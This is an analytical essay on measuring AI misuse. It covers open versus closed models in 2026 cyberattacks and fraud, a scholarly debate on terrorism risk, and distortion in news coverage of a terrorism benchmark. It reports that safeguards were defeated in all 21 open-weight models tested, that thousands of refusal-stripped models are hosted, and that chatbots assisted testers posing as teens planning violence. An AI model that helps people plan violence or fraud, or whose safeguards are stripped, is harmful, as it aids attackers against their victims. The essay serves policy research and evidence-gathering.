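For some of the most serious incidents of 2026, it is hard to tell whether an open model was used, because public reports name the framework rather than the model. Officials have tied a tool called Artex to breaches at the CIA and the FBI, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) classes Artex among agentic frameworks for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses. Such a framework directs a model, which can be open or closed.

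In the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Press coverage called the agents open-source, but that term describes the software around the model and doesn't establish whether the model's weights were public. Restricting open-weight models would have prevented the attack only if the agents relied on one and the attackers couldn't have substituted a closed model.

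### Fraud

Fraud is probably the crime in which AI affects the most victims, and the one for which official figures contain the least information about the model used. Europol warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was increasingly driving deception in online fraud. The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of about $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. It sorted them by type of scam, such as phishing or investment fraud, so the figures don't show whether a criminal used a language model, or which one.

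Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would only partly help, because a victim encounters only an email, a voice or a face on a video call. Some victims would suspect AI where there was none, and others would miss it because a well-written message from a model looks like one from a person. Even victims who guessed correctly wouldn't know which model was used.

Google's analysts read advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language underground forums in 2025 and found that almost every notable tool was advertised as supporting phishing. Other advertisements offered fake images for passing the identity checks that banks make on new customers. Sellers charged by subscription, with extra features at higher prices, as legitimate software companies do. The advertisements are evidence of demand, but they don't show how well the tools work. The tools aren't necessarily built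 on open models either, since a seller can also rename a closed model reached through an ordinary account.

There is good reason to think that AI helps fraudsters, but there is no sound way to divide the losses between open and closed models. Small models that anyone can run on a laptop can easily write a persuasive email, and refusals do little to prevent fraud when the message looks like normal business correspondence. Each new open model may therefore add almost nothing to fraud, even if AI as a whole has made it much worse.

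### Who can see the model

Companies that run closed models can watch for misuse. Google's analysts report that an Iranian state hacking group asked Gemini for help with a script and pasted in the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. Google would not have seen the request if the group had run an open model on its own computer.

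Investigators usually learn about the use of open models by luck or from other evidence. CrowdStrike could identify the models used by the four groups it examined because all four had left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers. More careful groups are presumably missing from the record. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers run AI inside cloud systems they have broken into, which gives them the victim's computing power and reduces outside monitoring. If they run the model itself there, they also avoid one of the main obstacles to using the largest open models, which is getting the hardware.

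The record could understate the use of open models if investigators identify them less often than closed ones. Suppose criminals commit 100 crimes with hosted closed models and 100 with open models run at home, and investigators identify the model in 40 of the first group but only four of the second. Open models would then account for about 9 per cent of the cases in which the model is known, although criminals used them in half of the crimes.

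Nobody has measured the detection rate, so the total number of crimes cannot be calculated from the four known cases. Those cases would imply 100 crimes if 4 per cent were detected, but only 20 if 20 per cent were. Anyone can produce as large a hidden total as they like by assuming a low enough rate, and the evidence could not rule it out.

The absence of known cases is compatible with anywhere from zero to several dozen crimes using local models, but not with hundreds, unless the detection rate is even lower than 4 per cent. At that rate, 75 such crimes would leave no known case only about 5 per cent of the time, and 200 almost never would.

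A crime is often easier to detect than the use of a model in it. A hospital knows when ransomware has locked its files, and a bank's customers know when their money has gone. If open models were used in more of these crimes than the record suggests, most of that harm is already counted in the crime totals but not attributed to the models. This isn't true of abuse images that stay on private devices, or of spying that nobody notices. The foundation says much of the AI-made imagery is on offline machines and encrypted networks that it can't monitor, so its counts must be too low by an unknown amount.

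The record can also exaggerate the role of published weights. A report that a hacker "used DeepSeek" may refer to DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have blocked the account. Many reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and so have a commercial reason to publicise new ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at breached organisations as well as the activity Google observes in Gemini, so it relies less on a single source.

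Police could improve the record with little extra effort. When they examine a suspect's computer, they could note which model files it holds, whether anyone had altered them, and whether the suspect had also used hosted services for the same purpose. Records from a few hundred seizures would give a first estimate of how many offenders run models locally, at least among those who get caught.

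## The dispute over describing AI as a tool of terrorism

Fraud affects far more people than terrorism does, yet terrorism is prominent in public arguments about open-weight models. Specialists disagree about whether it should be so prominent. In May 2026 Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study security at Coventry University, argued that people often overstate the risk of terrorists misusing generative AI. Adam Hadley, whose organisation runs the main terrorism benchmark, replied two months later. He accepted nearly all of their reasoning but thought that reasoning made open models look more dangerous.

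### What makes a technology useful to terrorists

The sceptics start from the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its maker intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made bombs with a Swiss pocket timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters. An affordance can also be false, when the user expects help the tool can't give. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions would be an example.

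Two published lists together contain 19 features that attract violent groups to a technology. Glazzard and his colleagues grouped these features under three criteria. Capability is what the technology can do, or what its users believe it can do. Availability is how easily they can make use of it. Effect is its physical results and its psychological impact on the people terrorists want to frighten or win over. The sceptics acknowledge that nobody has tested either list against evidence, so the criteria are more useful for organising an argument than for predicting what terrorists will adopt.

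The first of their four premises is that terrorists choose attack methods that are cheap, simple and reliable. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose a group to the police. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research institute, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. This is good evidence about which weapons terrorists choose, but a chatbot can advise someone who has already chosen a gun, so a preference for simple weapons is no reason to expect terrorists to ignore chatbots. The sceptics themselves say that terrorists are quick to adopt new ways of communicating.

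They also argue that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient at tasks such as translation, propaganda and research on targets, without giving them new abilities. Most of the recorded cases are consistent with this. But saving time can also lead to attacks that would otherwise have been abandoned. Under Righetti's assumptions about how quickly attackers give up, cutting the work from a year to three months would let four times as many finish, even if AI taught them nothing they couldn't have learned alone.

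The third premise is that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Researchers have imagined chatbots that radicalise people automatically and models that invent new weapons, but there is little evidence of either. The sceptics point out that al-Qaeda invested in chemical, biological and radiological weapons and still has not shown a serious ability to use them. They also cite another scholar's view that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. The interviews with former Boko Haram members, published two months later, contradict that view. The sceptics also note that few people have internet access in some countries with severe terrorism, such as Chad. The interviews weaken this point, since one connected unit could question chatbots for a whole faction, but they do not undermine the sceptics' doubts about new weapons.

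### What attention to terrorism costs

The sceptics' last premise concerns opportunity cost. Money and time spent preparing for AI-enabled terrorism can't go to other counter-terrorism measures, or to countering cyberattacks by states and organised criminals, which the sceptics consider potentially both more likely and more damaging. They also warn of an availability cascade, in which people find a danger more plausible because they keep hearing about it. They point out that fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction was part of the British and American case for invading Iraq. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, and nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

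Hadley makes the same kind of argument against funders of AI safety, who he says concentrate on AI escaping human control while criminals are already using AI for fraud and child sexual exploitation. Neither side estimates how much good the money would do elsewhere, or whether anyone would move it there. Without those estimates, an opportunity-cost argument can be made against almost any work on a rare danger.

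The argument is strongest against expensive or intrusive measures. CSIS warns, for example, that surveillance justified as counter-terrorism could grow into political monitoring. The argument is much weaker against the test Hadley wants, in which a developer tries to remove a model's refusals before publishing it. He thinks a competent team could do this in a few weeks, which would divert very few resources from other counter-terrorism work.

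### Whether stripped models meet the sceptics' criteria

Hadley's main reply is that a leading open model with its refusals removed, running on private hardware, is close to an ideal terrorist technology. It is cheap, easy to use, adaptable and hard to detect. The user needs no account, and no company can read the conversation or withdraw access. He argues that if terrorists prefer accessible and reliable technology, that is a reason to worry more about such models.

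Evidence supports what he says about removing safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards had been removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

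Other counts are hard to compare with that one because each used a different definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models by tracing links between models and datasets, and Hadley's organisation counted over 29,000 repositories in September 2026. In date order, the three figures fall by nearly half and then rise almost fivefold, but this doesn't show that the supply changed that way.

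The advantages Hadley describes are hard for an attacker to get at the same time. The largest models need expensive hardware, and an attacker who instead rented online access to one with its safeguards removed would still depend on a company that could keep records.

| Option | Cost and difficulty for the user | Who could see the conversation | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stripped model on a home computer | Low | Nobody else, unless police seize the computer | Behind the best models |
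| Largest stripped model on private hardware | Very high | Nobody else, unless police seize the hardware | Near the best, if stripping has not damaged it |
| Largest stripped model rented as an online service | Low | Whoever runs the service | Near the best, if stripping has not damaged it |
| Ordinary closed chatbot | Low | The developer | The best, but it refuses some requests |

Terrorists may be content with the first option. Broekaert and Clarke argue in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the weakness of local models matters little to terrorists, because they are good enough for many separate tasks. That is plausible for translation or simple code, but the simpler the task, the more likely it is that the attacker could have managed with a search engine. The trade-off will also shrink, since small models catch up with today's best within about a year.

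Even so, Hadley's reply mostly concerns availability, and the sceptics had already accepted that AI tools in general are available. An ideal score on availability doesn't show what effect a model stripped of its safeguards would have, specifically whether it would lead to more attacks or deadlier ones.

### Whether small gains add up

Hadley argues that people judge AI's effect by looking for one decisive disclosure when they should look at how small ones accumulate. A model that refuses to give bomb instructions may still correct a misunderstanding, help choose a target or talk someone out of hesitating. He argues that the effects of this help compound over weeks of conversation.

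Small gains at each stage of an attack can add up to a much larger gain overall. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If a model raises each chance to 55 per cent, the overall chance rises to 5 per cent, an increase of about three-fifths, although the gain would look trivial in a test of any one stage. If the model helps with only two stages, the increase is about a fifth. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and doubts that AI can remove these problems.

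The laboratory trial of 153 novices comes closest to a direct test. Participants with access to models did slightly better at most steps but did not clearly succeed more often overall, although the trial could easily have missed such an effect. It also did not measure encouragement, since its participants had no violent purpose for a model to strengthen.

Broekaert and Clarke, whose position falls between Hadley's and the sceptics', conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but adds only moderately to likelier uses, such as propaganda and planning. They expect small efficiencies to compound over time because terrorists' use of earlier technologies followed a similar path. Early experiments were clumsy, but repetition and cheaper commercial products improved the results until use suddenly grew. The Islamic State adapted small commercial drones, although analysts had dismissed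 drones because they imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military aircraft.

If AI follows the same course, today's modest results are a poor guide to the next few years. But people remember the example of drones because terrorists succeeded with them. Broekaert and Clarke acknowledge that earlier warnings about virtual and augmented reality overlooked how the Islamic State actually adopts technology. A forecaster would need to know how often clumsy early use leads to effective later use, and nobody in this debate gives that figure.

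CSIS also expects change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. That matters most where a group already carries out many attacks or lone attackers are common. The brief quotes the three sceptics on speculative scenarios, so its agreement with them on that point is not wholly independent.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

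Whether terrorists run open models on their own computers is a factual question. Broekaert and Clarke found users of an Islamic State chat server discussing such models by April 2026. One recommended them because questions would not go to a company that might report the user to the police. Another said he had used one to write code and called the result "flawless". These messages are direct evidence of interest but weaker evidence of use, since nobody verified the second user's claim. Records of models on seized computers would be stronger evidence of use, particularly if they showed that the suspect had used one while preparing an attack.

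One branch of the Islamic State took a less sophisticated official line. In June 2025 the magazine of its Khorasan province, which operates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, called the use of AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew that claim but left the rest of the article up. The article gave basic privacy advice and seemed to favour a hosted chatbot from the browser company Brave. It does little to settle the dispute between Hadley and the sceptics, because it is enthusiastic about AI but its advice is amateurish.

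Researchers could test accumulation more directly by giving people a harmless project that takes several weeks. Some participants would have a stripped model and others only a search engine, and the researchers would record who finished and who gave up. Such a trial would measure persistence, which single-question benchmarks and five-hour planning exercises cannot measure.

The dispute is partly about words. All sides expect gradual change, and the sceptics deny only that AI will transform terrorism. That claim cannot be tested until they define a transformation, such as a doubling in the share of plots that lead to an attack. How much a government should spend to guard against an unlikely but very deadly attack is also partly a question of values, so better evidence about the likelihood would reduce that disagreement but not end it.

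### How findings change on the way to a headline

In the terrorism benchmark's October 2026 results, three in five models failed. A single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail.

Fichten's report on the results for CBS News included that definition. McElroy's article, published the same day, was headlined *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Failing the test doesn't show that a model is likely to give such advice, because a model could refuse hundreds of requests, answer one and still fail.

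The Turkish news agency Anadolu covered the CBS story in two languages. Its English version, which The Express Tribune published, gave the proportion correctly and kept the finding that, with one exception, extremists did not seem to be using the tested models, but omitted the definition of failure. The headline of the Turkish version, *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), translates as a claim that three in five AI models stripped of their safeguards failed. That fraction was for all the tested models, and every stripped model had failed. A Turkish reader would conclude that two-fifths of stripped models are safe, and would learn nothing about failures among models with their safeguards intact. The Turkish version also left out the finding about extremist use.

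Four days later, the headline in TechCentral.ie said "almost two-thirds", although the article gave the figure as 60 per cent. Sixty per cent of 130 models is 78 failures, while two-thirds is nearly 87. The finding about extremist use came near the end of the article.

Some of the claims that went beyond the findings came from the researchers themselves. In July Tech Against Terrorism called its pilot results a conservative floor and added that "the real-world risk is higher", although the pilot had measured only what models would say. Hadley later described the third of responses that gave usable help as assistance towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, but the requests also covered other topics, such as secrecy. In October he said that loss of control over AI had "already happened" because people had broken the safeguards of many open models. The term usually refers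 to an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it, whereas a model with broken safeguards does what its user asks.

Hadley accurately reported the main scores from the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, but also used the model's failure to refuse hacking tasks as evidence of how it generally behaved before anyone removed its safeguards. The two agencies had tested only cyber abilities, so their results show that Kimi K3 would attempt an intrusion but don't show how it would answer someone planning a bombing.

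Reports about a real attack can lose context in the same way. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly alleged in a charge sheet that the main suspect in the November 2025 Delhi explosion had learned about making a device from YouTube and ChatGPT. McElroy mentioned only ChatGPT in the summary of an article whose headline was about AI assisting terror attacks. The omission matters because a suspect who also learned from videos may have needed the chatbot less.

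### What the word terrorism adds and leaves out

Calling open models a terrorist risk corrects some omissions. In capability tests, a good answer gets the same score whoever asks for it, while terrorism tests measure whether a model will help someone who has said they want to kill. The description also highlights that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and it gives weight to rare, very deadly events that a count of past cases would miss. CSIS defends "sustained vigilance" on biological weapons because of such events, although it thinks most terrorist groups have little interest in these weapons.

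Even mass killing doesn't fit neatly into the category of terrorism. CSIS is more worried about cults and people who want society to collapse than about groups with political aims, which have supporters they don't want to harm. A model would help an attacker with no cause just as much.

The word "terrorism" also makes ordinary crime easy to overlook. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents the same kind of model as a danger to computer networks. Its count of more than 6,500 such models in July would have suited a story about terrorism equally well, but readers would then have wanted counter-terrorism police to act rather than better network security.

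People debating open weights can also overlook hosted chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) describes an investigation by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose testers posed as 13-year-olds planning violence. Eight of ten popular chatbots assisted them. Attackers in most of the documented cases used hosted services, whose developers can still repair the safeguards. A government that concentrated on downloaded models would neglect the part of the problem it could most easily reduce.

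Hadley says the future of AI probably depends on open weights, and Tech Against Terrorism does not want them banned. CSIS expects AI to help counterterrorism by improving intelligence analysis and the detection of extremist posts, though false alarms could put innocent people under suspicion.

### Laws that treat AI as a terrorist threat

The clearest legislative example in the United States is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. As introduced in Congress in 2025, the bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year the terrorist threat from generative AI, including any incidents in which terrorists used or tried to use it. The bill would not set a safety standard for models or restrict the publication of weights.

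The US executive order of June 2026 on testing new models concerns cyber abilities, and the government's testing agreements with leading developers cover computer security, biology and chemical weapons. Hadley objects that nobody in government seems to plan regular tests of how models respond to a person who wants help with terrorism. He wants such tests to score willingness and uplift separately, because a model that agrees to help but gives poor answers needs a different fix from one that usually refuses but gives good answers when it does help. Tech Against Terrorism also asks governments to track the distribution of models whose safeguards have been removed.

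An annual assessment could supply some of the missing evidence if officials did more than count incidents. For each case, the department would need to record which model the person used, where it ran and what help it gave. It would also need to examine plots that did not involve AI, to tell whether people who used a model got any further than those who did not.
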